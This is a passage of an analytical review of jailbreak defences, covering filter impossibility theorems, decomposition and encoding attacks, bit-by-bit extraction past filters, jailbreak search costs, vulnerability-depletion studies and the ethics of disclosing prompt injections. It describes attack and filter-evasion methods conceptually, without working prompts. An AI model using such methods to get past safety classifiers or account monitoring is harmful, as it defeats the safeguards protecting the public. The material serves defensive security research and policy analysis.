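The theorem's strict result also applies only to filters that look at the answer alone, as Glukhov and colleagues noted. Anthropic's exchange classifier considers the user's input as well, so it could detect an instruction to use a code. Codes can also make the model worse at its task, as Cunningham and colleagues found with their two scrambling jailbreaks.

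Glukhov and colleagues had another argument, which does not depend on codes. A user can ask for several harmless things in separate conversations and assemble them into something harmful. They wrote this as

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ),

where w is the forbidden whole, the e's are permitted parts and S is the structure that joins them. Their main example was ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. Its individual functions can all have innocent uses, and a filter that sees one conversation at a time has no way to know what the user plans to do with them.

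The danger is limited because the user has to know S. Letters of the alphabet are harmless parts too, but anyone who can arrange them into working instructions already has the instructions. The model's contribution varies between that extreme and the ransomware case, and Glukhov and colleagues thought people would have to assess the risk case by case.

If the developer permits every part, the user hasn't jailbroken anything. The argument therefore shows that some misuse could continue even if working jailbreak prompts ran out, not that they never will. Neither a single-prompt fix nor a class fix would stop that misuse, because the developer permits every prompt involved.

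In the most extreme version, a filter permits only two possible outputs, but a user can still recover a forbidden text one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, a text of 2,000 characters would take 16,000 separate conversations. A filter that checked each conversation separately would flag none of them, but someone monitoring the account would probably notice. Glukhov and colleagues recommended that developers treat the matter as a security problem and use standard security tools, such as access controls and user monitoring, instead of hoping for a perfect classifier.

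### Filters weaker than the model

The most technical argument starts from the fact that classifiers that filter prompts usually have to use much less computing power than the model they guard. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) used cryptography to show that a filter that runs faster than the model it guards can miss prompts that the model understands. A revised version passed peer review and appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

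The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is a message that anyone can lock quickly but that takes a set amount of computation to open, and using more computers in parallel doesn't speed this up. The standard proposal, from 1996, uses the calculation

r^(2^t) mod n,

which means squaring the number r, t times in a row, and keeping only the remainder on division by n. The number n is the product of two secret primes. A person who knows the primes can take a shortcut, while everyone else apparently has to do the squarings one after another. Nobody has proved that there is no other shortcut, which is why this is an assumption. Quantum computers could break this version, though cryptographers have since proposed others that might withstand them.

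Ball and colleagues proved that for any sufficiently varied source G of harmless prompts, there exist a model M′ and another source of prompts G′, about as fast as G, such that prompts from G′ can make M′ produce harmful output, and no filter that runs significantly faster than M′ can distinguish them from prompts from G. If such a filter lets the harmless prompts through, it must therefore let the prompts from G′ through too. The proof relies on a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not.

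The words "there exist" matter because M′ is a model that the researchers designed for the proof. It looks for hidden puzzles and follows the instructions inside them. In the 2025 version, the researchers conceded that this behaviour may be contrived, but replied that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real ones. Their example was a flaw in Ethereum contracts that people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity until thieves used it in 2016 to take more than $60 million.

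Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) gave a better answer in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*. An outside body that imposes a filter without access to a model's internals needs one that works for every model, so a single counterexample rules out a guarantee. They are right, and this is a serious problem for a regulator who hopes to make untrusted models safe from the outside. It matters less to a developer, who has to protect only one model and can inspect and retrain it. The theorem does not show that this model has the weakness.

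The Quanta Magazine headline *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) suggests a result about all AI systems. In the article, Greg Gluch, one of the researchers, described the question more narrowly, as whether anyone can align language models externally "without understanding how they work inside".

A developer could avoid the theorem's limits by running a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues objected that somebody would then have to align the filter, and that a trustworthy filter that powerful could replace the model. Using the model's own internals also avoids the limits, and takes less computation. Anthropic's linear probe does this, so it is not an external filter of the kind the theorem covers. The probe may still be insecure, but Ball and colleagues haven't proved that it is. Its design also fits their conclusion that a system's judgement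 should not be separate from its intelligence.

Ball and colleagues proved a similar theorem about filters that check answers, and here even a filter slower than the model fails. But the theorem applies only when harm is difficult to recognise, as in their example of a business plan that subtly steers a company away from certain clients. They accept that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Many of the answers that developers most want to block, such as a recipe for a known weapon, seem closer to the easy case, although harm is harder to recognise in coded answers.

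The 2026 version adds small experiments with two free filters and 1,097 published jailbreak prompts. Meta's Llama Guard 2 let 34% of the prompts through, and Google's ShieldGemma let 79% through. Disguising the prompts with simple codes raised these rates to as much as 88% and 92%, although one code made no real difference to ShieldGemma. The experiments show that these two filters were weak, but they are not much of a test of the theorem, because a simple code is very different from a time-lock puzzle and a filter that uses little compute can learn to recognise it. Peng and colleagues' retrained classifier learned to block an attack that put requests in code, among others.

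*The Defense Trilemma* (April 2026) gives another impossibility result, this one about wrappers, which are defences that sit around a model and process its input. A wrapper cannot eliminate every failure if it is continuous (roughly, it treats similar inputs similarly) and preserves the model's usefulness. This is more general than a theorem about one contrived model, because it constrains the defence. But it may not cover a filter that passes one prompt and blocks a slightly different one, since such a sudden jump is not obviously continuous. Eliminating every failure is also a very high standard, which a wrapper that left one failure in a billion attempts would not meet.

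### Whether red-teaming can cover the space

A related argument concerns testing rather than defences, and would mean that developers cannot know how many working prompts they have missed. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) considers attacks developed on one neural network and then used on another. Such attacks work when some of the inputs that fool the first network also fool the second. The paper cites 2017 research that found that the inputs that fool a network can fill a connected region with about 25 dimensions, meaning that an attacker can vary an input in about 25 independent directions and still fool the network. With so many directions, the regions for different networks are likely to overlap.

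A tester who wanted full coverage would have to find all the overlaps. Dividing each of 25 dimensions into only ten steps gives 10^25 combinations, which is too many to check. Cox and Bunzel add that a related optimisation problem belongs to a class with no known efficient exact method. They conclude that full coverage, and perhaps "even adequate coverage", may be infeasible.

Cox and Bunzel's doubt about full coverage is well founded, but they give little support for the claim about adequate coverage. A tester can estimate a failure rate from a sample, as pollsters do, at least for attacks that resemble the sample. Cox and Bunzel themselves propose testing a network with attacks from several substitute networks, some similar to it and some very different, and estimating the overall risk from the results. This partial method is meant to cover as much as possible and make attacks harder, which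 would make little sense if incomplete testing were worthless.

The paper is a preprint and names no journal or conference that has reviewed it. It reports no experiments and mostly discusses networks that classify images. The figure of 25 dimensions may not apply to jailbreaks, because an image can change by tiny amounts in any direction, whereas a prompt can change only by whole tokens.

Cox later applied the argument to language models without testing whether it holds for them. In her newsletter post *AI Red Teaming Has A Subspace Solution*, Cox (2026) wrote that critics had spent months demanding proof of the 25-dimension claim, and she correctly replied that it came from the 2017 research. She also claimed that her method can map the vulnerable regions of any AI system. This is hard to reconcile with the paper, which describes mapping them as probably infeasible and offers the method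 as a substitute.

### The cost of finding a prompt

A proof that a working prompt exists does not show how long it would take to find. A combination lock has a code that opens it, but the lock still protects a bicycle if a thief would need all night to try the combinations. Wolf and colleagues' theorem limits how long a working prompt needs to be. A seven-sentence prompt takes a minute to type, but there are far too many seven-sentence texts to try them all.

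*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) proves that finding a prompt of moderate length that makes a model perform a given task to a given standard is NP-hard. An efficient method that worked in every case would also solve a large family of famous problems for which no efficient method is known. The result concerns prompting in general, not jailbreaks in particular. It offers defenders limited reassurance because it has the same weakness as Ball and colleagues' theorem. The proof constructs special models and tasks that are hard to search, but an attacker faces a particular commercial model, which may be easy to search. The paper notes that people find effective prompts by optimisation in practice, as Zou and colleagues did with their suffixes.

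An attacker who searches on a company's own service also risks losing the account. Suppose that each try succeeds with probability q, that monitoring catches the attacker with probability m, and that otherwise the attacker tries again. The chance of success before the company closes the account is

q/(q + m).

Suppose, as an invented example, that one try in 1,000 succeeds and monitoring catches one in 100. The attacker then has about a 9% chance of success per account and needs about 11 accounts on average. If a fix cuts the success rate to one try in 100,000, the attacker needs about 1,000 accounts. Working prompts exist in both cases, so an existence theorem applies equally to both. The calculation understates the attacker's chances because it assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failed tries. Real attackers adapt, and some can open new accounts cheaply.

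Monitoring also doesn't stop attackers from searching for prompts elsewhere. An attacker can develop a prompt on an open-weight model, where no company is watching, and try it on a commercial one only when it is ready. Zou and colleagues did this in 2023, and their suffixes worked far better on some commercial models than on others. Once someone posts a working prompt, others can use it without doing their own search until the developer blocks it.

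## Whether fixing prompts makes the next one harder to find

A developer who fixes a prompt hopes the next attacker will have to search longer for another. Software makers hope for the same when they repair security flaws, and people in computer security have argued for more than twenty years about whether it happens. In a 2014 speech at the Black Hat security conference, copied on Kill Screen, the security specialist Dan Geer said that fixing one flaw out of six is a real improvement, while fixing one out of 6,000 has no detectable value. He credited the underlying question to the cryptographer Bruce Schneier.

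Geer believed flaws were scarce enough that fixing them was worthwhile. He wanted the US government to offer ten times any competing bid for every flaw on the market and then publish them all, so that software makers could repair them and rival governments' stockpiles would become worthless. He admitted that if flaws were plentiful, the plan would only waste money. He gave no count of flaws to support his belief, and he thought software written by machines might change his answer, though he couldn't say in which direction.

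### Few flaws or many

Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) tested whether fixing flaws uses up a limited supply. If it does, people should find new flaws in the same product more and more slowly. Rescorla used ICAT, a US government index of known flaws, to follow four operating systems from their release. Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1 each had more than 100 recorded flaws, while Red Hat Linux 7.0 had 51 and FreeBSD 4.0 had 39. He fitted straight lines and decay curves to the number found in each quarter, and no fit showed a statistically significant decline. He also grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, and of the four years he examined, only flaws from 1999 showed a clear decline in discovery.

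When Rescorla pooled all 1,391 flaws with usable dates, he did get a falling curve. He thought it exaggerated the decline, because products released late in the period hadn't existed long enough to have any old flaws. Even so, the decline was slow. He put the half-life, the time it takes to find half the remaining flaws, at about 2.5 years in one passage and about 3.5 in another, and the curve he fitted implies about 2.8.

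Rescorla concluded only that he couldn't rule out a constant rate of discovery, not that the rate is constant. With only 39 flaws in a product, a real decline could be hard to detect. He also had no measure of how many people were looking for flaws. If more people look as a product becomes popular, the number of reports can stay steady even as fewer flaws remain.

A commentator on the technology blog Freedom to Tinker (2004) estimated that commercial software has about one serious flaw per 3,000 lines of code. A product with 30 million lines would then have about 10,000 flaws, and a developer who fixed 100 a year would need a century to fix them all, even without adding any. The commentator read Rescorla's analysis as suggesting that the supply of flaws was "practically inexhaustible".

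Others thought Rescorla had asked for the wrong kind of proof. In *RE: Paper announcement*, a reply on a security mailing list, Whelan (2004) compared the developer to a sailor bailing out a leaking ship, who may not see the water level fall but would be foolish to stop. The comparison suits a product whose developer keeps adding code, and with it new flaws. It doesn't answer Rescorla's main test, because he followed individual releases and assumed that the patches added no new flaws.

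Ozment and Schechter found a more encouraging answer with better data in *Milk or Wine* (2006), a study of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long given priority to security. ICAT did not reliably record when a flaw had entered the software, so they worked this out from the history of the source code. Over seven and a half years people reported 140 flaws, and 87 of these had been there from the start. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. In the model that best fitted the data, the expected rate fell from one original flaw every 20 days at the beginning to one every 42 days at the end, and people had found an estimated 67.6% of the original flaws.

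Even in this favourable case, people took at least 2.6 years to report half the original flaws. In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment (2005) had used a smaller dataset and predicted a faster decline. He later added a note withdrawing that part of his analysis, because the larger dataset showed that the decline began later and was more gradual.

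Ozment and Schechter couldn't measure effort either, so reports might have dropped partly because fewer people were looking. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found a similar problem in 292 reports of flaws in software from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The number of fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of people making them. But the OpenBSD trend does seem to have lasted. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the record to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. Both products became more secure with age, although their developers did not necessarily write safer code than before.

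### How long the next one takes

A simple model makes Geer's arithmetic more exact. Suppose a system has N flaws, and searchers find any particular one at an average rate of r per month. If they find flaws independently of one another, they find Nr flaws a month in total, so the expected wait for the next one is

1/(Nr).

If Nr equals 1, searchers find one flaw a month on average. The system could have 100 flaws that are fairly easy to find or a million that are very hard to find. An outsider who sees only the monthly reports can't tell which, but the two systems respond very differently to repairs.

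| Flaws at the start | What the developer fixes | Flaws left | Expected wait for the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50, one at a time | 50 | 2 months |
| 1,000,000 | 50, one at a time | 999,950 | 1 month and about 2 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 90%, with one class fix | 100,000 | 10 months |

After the class fix, the large system still has a thousand times as many flaws as the small one had at the start, yet the wait is ten times as long. If a fix removes a share f of the flaws, the wait becomes

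1/((1 − f)Nr),

and the size of the original supply makes no difference to the improvement, whether the flaws are errors in software or working jailbreak prompts.

Real flaws are not all equally easy to find. If searchers find the first at rate r₁, the second at r₂ and so on, the expected wait is

1/(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N).

The effect of a fix then depends on how much of this total rate it removes. Suppose ten easy flaws out of 100 account for 90% of all discoveries. Fixing those ten makes the wait for the next discovery ten times as long, although 90 flaws remain. People tend to report the flaws that are easiest to find, so repairing what they report should help more than the number of repaired flaws suggests. This advantage disappears if the developer blocks only the reported wording of a jailbreak, because an equally easy variant remains.

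New versions bring new flaws. If the developer in the last row of the table releases a new model with another 400,000 flaws, equally hard to find, the wait falls from ten months to two. Over many releases, suppose that the developer adds a flaws a month on average, fixes everything that people report, and removes k flaws with each fix. The supply stops growing or shrinking when additions equal removals, or a = kNr. The expected wait is then

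k/a.

If a system gains two new flaws a month and each fix removes only one, searchers eventually find a flaw every half month, and the number of flaws holds steady, like the water level in Whelan's leaking ship. If each fix removes 20 flaws, the time between finds settles at ten months. A system can take years to reach this balance, and a developer who releases a very different model every few months may never reach it.

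In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues on Microsoft's AI red team give examples of how new abilities add weaknesses. Larger models often understand codes that smaller ones can't read, so an attacker can hide a request in a code that wouldn't have worked on a smaller model. One model that accepted images usually refused illegal requests typed as text but often complied when the same instructions appeared in an image.

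Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that, although Microsoft gave its Phi-3.5 models safety training only in English, the models' refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. They cautioned that less widely used languages might be different. Still, some protection carries over, so a new language or a new release doesn't always bring new working prompts.

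### Estimating the supply from rediscoveries

Rediscovery, the independent finding of a flaw that someone else already knows about, can be used to estimate N. If people find 100 flaws a year in a product, and any given flaw has a 10% chance of being found within a year, the product has about 1,000 flaws. If the chance were only 0.01%, it would have about a million.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, studied more than 2,600 flaws, nearly all of them serious, in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone system Android, and OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet traffic. Of these, 12.7% were rediscoveries, meaning that at least two parties had reported them independently. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android, but only two of the 57 OpenSSL flaws had a second finder. The first version, published three months earlier, gave rates about three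 percentage points higher for both browsers. It had wrongly counted as rediscoveries some reports that came from the same person or that Google's own testing software had generated.

These rates cover only the period between the first report and the public announcement, since few people report a flaw that is already public. The chance that someone else would eventually have found the flaw is therefore higher than these rates. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report.

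RAND, a policy research institute, found lower rates in a private collection of 200 software flaws, most of which the software's makers had not known about (*Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities*, 2017). A zero-day vulnerability is one that attackers can use before the maker learns of it. Herr and colleagues report that outsiders rediscovered an average of 5.76% of RAND's flaws within a year and fewer than 1% within 90 days. The security company Flashpoint quotes RAND's estimate that an average of 6.9 years passes between such a flaw's private discovery and its public disclosure. Herr and colleagues attribute much of the gap between the two studies to differences in data and method.

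Lillian Ablon, one of the RAND researchers, suggested in a joint conference presentation, *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Ablon, Herr and colleagues, 2017), that the long lifetimes and low rediscovery rates might arise because flaws are dense or because they are hard to find. Rediscovery alone can't settle this, because in the model a low rediscovery rate means that r is small, and a small r is compatible with any N. To estimate N, one also needs to know how many flaws people find in total. If they find very few, the flaws may be both rare and well hidden.

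The estimate is probably too low, because easy flaws are over-represented among both first finds and rediscoveries. Rescorla suspected that several people find the obvious flaws while a large number of others are almost never found. People who use the same tools also tend to look in the same places. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for three years before two teams found it within days of each other, which would be very unlikely if everyone searched at random.

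Still, rediscovery rates of 5% to 20% suggest that the supply of flaws is limited enough for repairs to matter, at least among the flaws that capable people find. If the supply were endless and every flaw were equally hard to find, two people would almost never find the same one.

A developer that receives many jailbreak reports could estimate its own supply this way, but it would have to decide when two reports describe the same jailbreak. People who use the same technique rarely write the same words, so a developer that counts by exact wording will see almost no repeats, and the supply will look endless. Counting by technique may show many repeats and a much smaller supply. Ozment and Schechter had a milder version of this problem and counted closely related flaws reported within a few days as one. For jailbreaks, the sensible unit is whatever a single fix removes, so a developer that can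 retrain a classifier to block a whole technique should count techniques.

### What a universal jailbreak costs to find

The software studies had trouble separating how hard flaws were to find from how hard people were looking. Tests of AI models can avoid this problem by holding the attacker's effort fixed or measuring it. FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave runs, ran such a test on four models in July 2026. Its researchers broke known jailbreaks into their component techniques, wrote software that recombines them, and sent the models several hundred thousand prompts. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical or cyber attacks. For each model, the researchers estimated how much an attacker using their software would have to spend to find one.

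The weakest model was xAI's Grok 4.5. An attack that worked in every domain cost $58 to develop, and one limited to cyber attacks cost $24. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost less than $300. The researchers found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini, but no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They estimated that finding a universal jailbreak for either Fable or Sol, if one exists, would probably cost more than $14,000.

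Every model faced the same attacks, so differences in effort can't explain the gap of at least 240 times between the weakest and the strongest. This is strong evidence that safeguards can make a known kind of search much harder. It is weaker evidence about fixing reported prompts, because FAR.AI compared different companies' products at one time rather than following one product through a series of fixes. FAR.AI credits the strongest results to more than a year of investment in layered defences, which would have included fixes to reported jailbreaks among much other work.

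FAR.AI also says that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack for which a defence already exists. Developers of the weaker models could therefore copy defences that their competitors already use. But the finding follows partly from the design of the test, since software that recombines known techniques is unlikely to discover an unknown class. It therefore doesn't show that most weaknesses belong to known classes.

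The $14,000 figure is a lower limit, and the true cost for the two strongest models could be slightly higher or many times higher. A test that finds nothing can only set a lower limit, which rises the longer the testers search. In general, if they spend S dollars on independent attempts without success, they can be 95% confident that the average cost of a success is more than about S/3.

The cost could also be lower for a better attacker. FAR.AI's headline figures assume an attacker who makes little effort, and for some models, involving an expert produced about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. If an expert had the same effect on one of the strongest models, the cost would fall from $14,000 to about $1,400. Measured robustness generally falls once attackers can study a defence and adapt to it. FAR.AI also tested only a representative set of attacks and kept some in reserve, and it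 warns that a good result does not certify a model as secure.

The dollar figures are the cost of searching for a jailbreak, not what anyone would pay for one. According to RAND's summary, the price of a zero-day exploit depends less on the labour that went into it than on its inherent value, the lack of supply and other factors. A jailbreak that cost $58 to find could likewise be worth far more to someone with a use for it.

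An attacker can also choose which model to attack. Anyone who needs only the abilities of Grok 4.5 can spend $58 to attack it, and no improvement to Fable 5 will change that. FAR.AI concludes that the security of the whole field depends heavily on its weakest capable models. A single developer's fixes still matter when its model can do something dangerous that the weaker ones can't, which is often true of the most capable models.

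Anthropic's bounty results are closer to a record of one company's defences over time. Red-teamers found fewer serious jailbreaks per attempt in the newest classifier system than in the oldest, but the counts are too small to show how much harder the search became. Any improvement would also come more from redesigning the classifiers than from fixing prompts one at a time.

Public tests such as Anthropic's are hard to compare with a small team's work, because a large crowd can quickly break a system that would hold out against a few people for months. Suppose a universal jailbreak takes 1,000 hours to find on average. One person working full time would need about six months, but if 1,000 people each try for an hour, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will succeed. A popular model may therefore be jailbroken soon after release even if its safeguards are better than the last model's.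 A fair comparison divides the number of jailbreaks found by the hours people spent searching.

### A costlier search or a smaller supply

If working prompts become harder to find, that doesn't prove they have become scarce. A company can make the search slower and riskier by closing suspicious accounts, for example, without stopping any prompt from working. The added difficulty still affects attackers now, whatever its cause.

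Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that no developer can guarantee safety by technical means alone, citing the theoretical result that a long enough prompt can draw out anything a model might say. They think developers should instead aim to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. They recommend "break-fix cycles", repeated rounds of attack and repair, which Microsoft used on its Phi-3 models. They warn that a repair can introduce new risks, so developers have to keep attacking the model after each one. They also think regulation can help, by requiring better security from companies and punishing attackers.

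This argument is based on experience, not measurement. In January 2025, Bullwinkel and colleagues thought that most models could still be jailbroken with few resources, so real attackers did not need resource-intensive methods. FAR.AI's figures suggest that this was still true of two leading models eighteen months later.

How much a developer has to raise the cost of a jailbreak depends on the attacker. Someone who wants a chatbot to tell rude jokes will probably give up long before spending $14,000. A well-funded group planning a chemical attack could easily afford that, though it might lack the skill or worry about detection. To stop such a group, a developer would have to raise the cost by far more than FAR.AI could measure, or rely on other protections.

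Bullwinkel and colleagues hope that today's prompt injections will become like buffer overflows, which still exist but are much harder to exploit now that other defences are in place. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data than a block of memory can hold, which can let an attacker run their own code. The researchers use "prompt injection" loosely and include one of their own jailbreaks in the term.

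OpenBSD's developers added checks that detect some overflows and began placing data at unpredictable locations in memory. Ozment and Schechter noted that such measures make flaws less severe without removing them. Their count of flaws did not reflect this reduction in severity, so it probably understated how much safer the system had become. A count of jailbreak reports could likewise understate how much safer a model had become if its developer had made each jailbreak less useful.

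The reason prompts have become harder to find matters more when someone invents a better way to search. If a class fix has removed most working prompts, a new search method has few left to find. If the prompts are still there but well hidden, the new method can suddenly make them easier to find. In software, programs called fuzzers make hidden flaws easier to find by feeding a product huge amounts of junk data until it crashes. Herr and colleagues point out that when such a tool is widely available, malicious searchers are more likely to use it too.

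People who attack AI models have similar tools. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which it describes as an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A method like this raises r, perhaps by a great deal, without adding to N. A developer who had relied on jailbreaks being hard to find would need a new class fix, even if nothing in its own product had changed.

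Making jailbreaks harder to find can also change who looks for them. Geer said that software makers had made flaws so hard to find that the search had turned from a hobby into a job. Hobbyists had published quickly to get credit before anyone else did, but professionals wanted money and kept their finds to themselves. Geer thought that, as a result, a growing share of attacks used flaws unknown to the makers. If jailbreaks follow the same course, fewer people will post them for fun. A developer could then see public jailbreaks become rare while people with more money or patience still have ones that work.

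## What publication gives attackers, defenders and users

Someone who finds a jailbreak can announce that it exists, describe the kind of technique, post a working template that readers fill in with their own request, or release a full set of prompts with the model's answers. Arguments about disclosure often treat these as a single choice. Byrden (2004) complained about this in computer security, in a mailing list message titled *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*. He wrote that people who favour disclosure don't want to reveal everything, and called the assumption that they do "an unhelpful oversimplification".

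### What each level gives away

The table assumes that the jailbreak is new and that the developer hasn't fixed it yet.

| What the finder publishes | What an attacker saves | What the model's developer learns | What other developers learn | What users and buyers learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That a jailbreak exists | Time spent on models that may be too hard to break | That the safeguards have a gap somewhere | That they should test their own models | That the safeguards failed at least once |
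| The kind of technique | The search for an idea | What to look for and train against | Whether their defences cover it | Whether other products may share the weakness |
| A working template | Almost the whole search | How to reproduce the failure and test a fix | Whether the same text works on their models | How to check the claim themselves |
| A full prompt set with outputs | The search, and sometimes the need for a model | Material for retraining and measurement | The same material | How often the attack works and how good the answers are |

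Even an announcement can help attackers decide where to search. In July 2026 the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported that AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol within hours. The same month, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported that FAR.AI's researchers had found none. Both results could be right, because FAR.AI's headline figures assume an attacker who makes little effort. A buyer who read only one could badly misjudge the model, so an announcement is more useful if it includes who searched, for how long and with what tools.

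Buyers learn little from a bare announcement that a product has been jailbroken. Schulhoff argues in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit* that automated red-teaming always succeeds because no current language model is fully robust. If a buyer already thinks there is a 99% chance that someone can jailbreak a product, a successful demonstration can only raise that to 100%. FAR.AI's cost estimates are more informative because they differ so much between models. They also show attackers that Grok 4.5 is the cheap target.

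An attacker with a working template avoids the work of searching for one and much of the risk. In the earlier invented example, an attacker who succeeded once in 1,000 tries had about a 9% chance of success before the company closed the account. If a published template works half the time, and monitoring is no better at spotting it, the chance rises to about 98%.

The model's answers need separate treatment from the prompts because they can stay dangerous after the developer has blocked the prompt. If an appendix includes correct weapon instructions, anyone can read them without a jailbreak. Researchers can publish a score instead of the answers, as Sharma and colleagues did when they counted how many technical details an answer contained.

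Attack tools don't fit neatly into these levels. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) withheld his attack prompts but released the model that wrote them, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 he had trained to attack other models. In his preliminary tests, GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks, so the release gives attackers help that ordinary chatbots often refuse to give. In 15 conversations with three leading models, the released model produced four jailbreaks, three of them on the first try. A skilled person could build something similar, since the training took about ten hours on one processor, but the released model may be more useful than the withheld prompts to anyone who can run it.

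### When disclosure helps security

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) noted that computer scientists and soldiers give opposite advice about secrecy. Computer scientists say there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. Swire distinguished four typical cases by how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

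| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

Open-source programmers publish their code because they expect outsiders to improve it and attackers to learn little. An army that revealed its traps would help the enemy without strengthening its own side. Republishing public-domain information changes little because it is already so widely available. Swire's information-sharing case is the hardest to judge because disclosure greatly helps both attackers and defenders. In *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, a message announcing the article, Swire (2004) concluded that both slogans are often wrong.

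In an earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), Swire explained why secrecy tends to work worse for computers. A pit covered with leaves may catch the first trespasser, but others soon learn to walk round it. Attackers can likewise probe a firewall or a mass-market program repeatedly and tell each other what they learn, as people who jailbreak chatbots do. But intruders can pass a hidden camera many times without noticing it. An AI company may therefore gain from keeping secret how it monitors accounts, even though attackers can find out by trial and error what its classifier blocks.

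Swire found that disclosure helps defenders most when a system has many third-party users, no one can warn only the friendly ones, and no one has the authority to make them put defences in place. A jailbreak of a model on its developer's own servers doesn't fit this description well, because the finder can write to the developer privately and the developer can fix it for every customer. The argument for publishing is stronger when hundreds of businesses run an open-weight model behind their own filters, because the finder has no list of whom to warn. But publication would also reach people who use downloaded copies with no filter.

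The model can't settle close cases because it ranks effects as high or low without attaching numbers. *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a post on Shostack + Friends Blog, praised the article but called the model "semi-mathematical" for this reason. The model also leaves out commercial motives, which *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* (Swire, 2006) treated as a separate influence on what organisations reveal. An AI company might prefer silence about a jailbreak because rivals would use the news, even if publication would make its users safer.

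### One premise, two conclusions

Security researcher Michael Bargury argued in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025) that nobody can fix prompt injection. He said that if a company blocks one prompt, another appears, often the same day, and that calling the problem fixed gives users a false sense of security. He therefore wanted people to share successful injections openly, as security teams share malware. He argued that users need vivid examples to decide how much power to give an AI agent, and that companies won't hold back risky features without public scrutiny.

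Seven months later, Disesdi Cox started from nearly the same premise and reached the opposite conclusion. In a post quoted at length in *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC* (Miessler, 2025), she wrote that these attacks "are not patchable" and that hardening a system against 50,000 prompts would still leave a nearly infinite number of variants. She therefore argued that publishing successful prompts makes nobody safer and gives attackers a starting point for producing variants until one works. She accused red-teaming companies that post their prompt libraries of endangering their own clients.

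The premise they share doesn't settle the matter, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the same number of people each day would misuse a jailbreak if they had it, and a share s of them would find it without help. If the finder reports it privately, only that share can misuse it until a fix arrives after T(private) days. If the finder publishes it, all of them can, until a fix arrives after T(public) days. Publishing reduces total misuse only if

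T(public) / T(private) < s.

If one in ten would-be attackers would have found the jailbreak anyway, publication has to make the fix more than ten times as fast to reduce overall misuse. If nine in ten would have found it, shortening the time to a fix from ten days to just under nine is enough.

Bargury and Cox both assume that no real fix will come, so publication can't bring one sooner. The case for publishing then depends on s. Bargury's remark that another prompt surfaces the same day implies that s is close to 1. Publication would then give attackers almost nothing, and a small benefit to users would justify it. Cox's argument requires s to be low, so that most attackers depend on what others publish. That is possible even with an endless supply of prompts, if they are hard to find from scratch.

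Yu and colleagues' experiment supports Cox on one point. Their program turned nearly all of its failed prompts into working ones, so a prompt to start from is useful to an attacker who has such a program. But public collections already contain hundreds of these starting prompts, so one more of the same kind adds little. Her argument is stronger for a new technique or for a prompt that someone has already tested against a particular client's system.

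The comparison with malware is also weaker than Bargury suggests. Security teams mostly share malware that criminals are already using, so the criminals learn little from it, but a researcher's new prompt may be known to nobody else. Bargury writes that defenders share malware "or rather its hash", a short fingerprint that lets a program recognise a file but can't infect anyone. A prompt has no equally useful fingerprint, because changing one word changes the hash. Defenders therefore need the prompt itself, or a description good enough to write similar ones.

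The security consultant Daniel Miessler replied to Cox that incomplete defences are still worth having. He argued that cutting the risk by 50% to 90% is a large gain, and that defenders need to know how attacks work to achieve it. He also thought that capable attackers already know how to build programs that combine and vary attack prompts, so they learn nothing new from published prompts.

Miessler gave no source for his range of 50% to 90%, but Peng and colleagues' retrained classifier did better than that in tests. The classifier learned from examples that a finder could have sent privately, so the experiment supports giving prompts to the developer but doesn't show that anyone else needs them. One possible reason to share prompts more widely is that many companies build their own products on a model and have to defend those products too.

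His claim about capable attackers may well be true, but publication mainly helps people who want harmful answers and lack the skill or patience to search. It therefore matters little if the main danger is a skilled criminal group, and much more if the danger is thousands of less skilled people each trying something.

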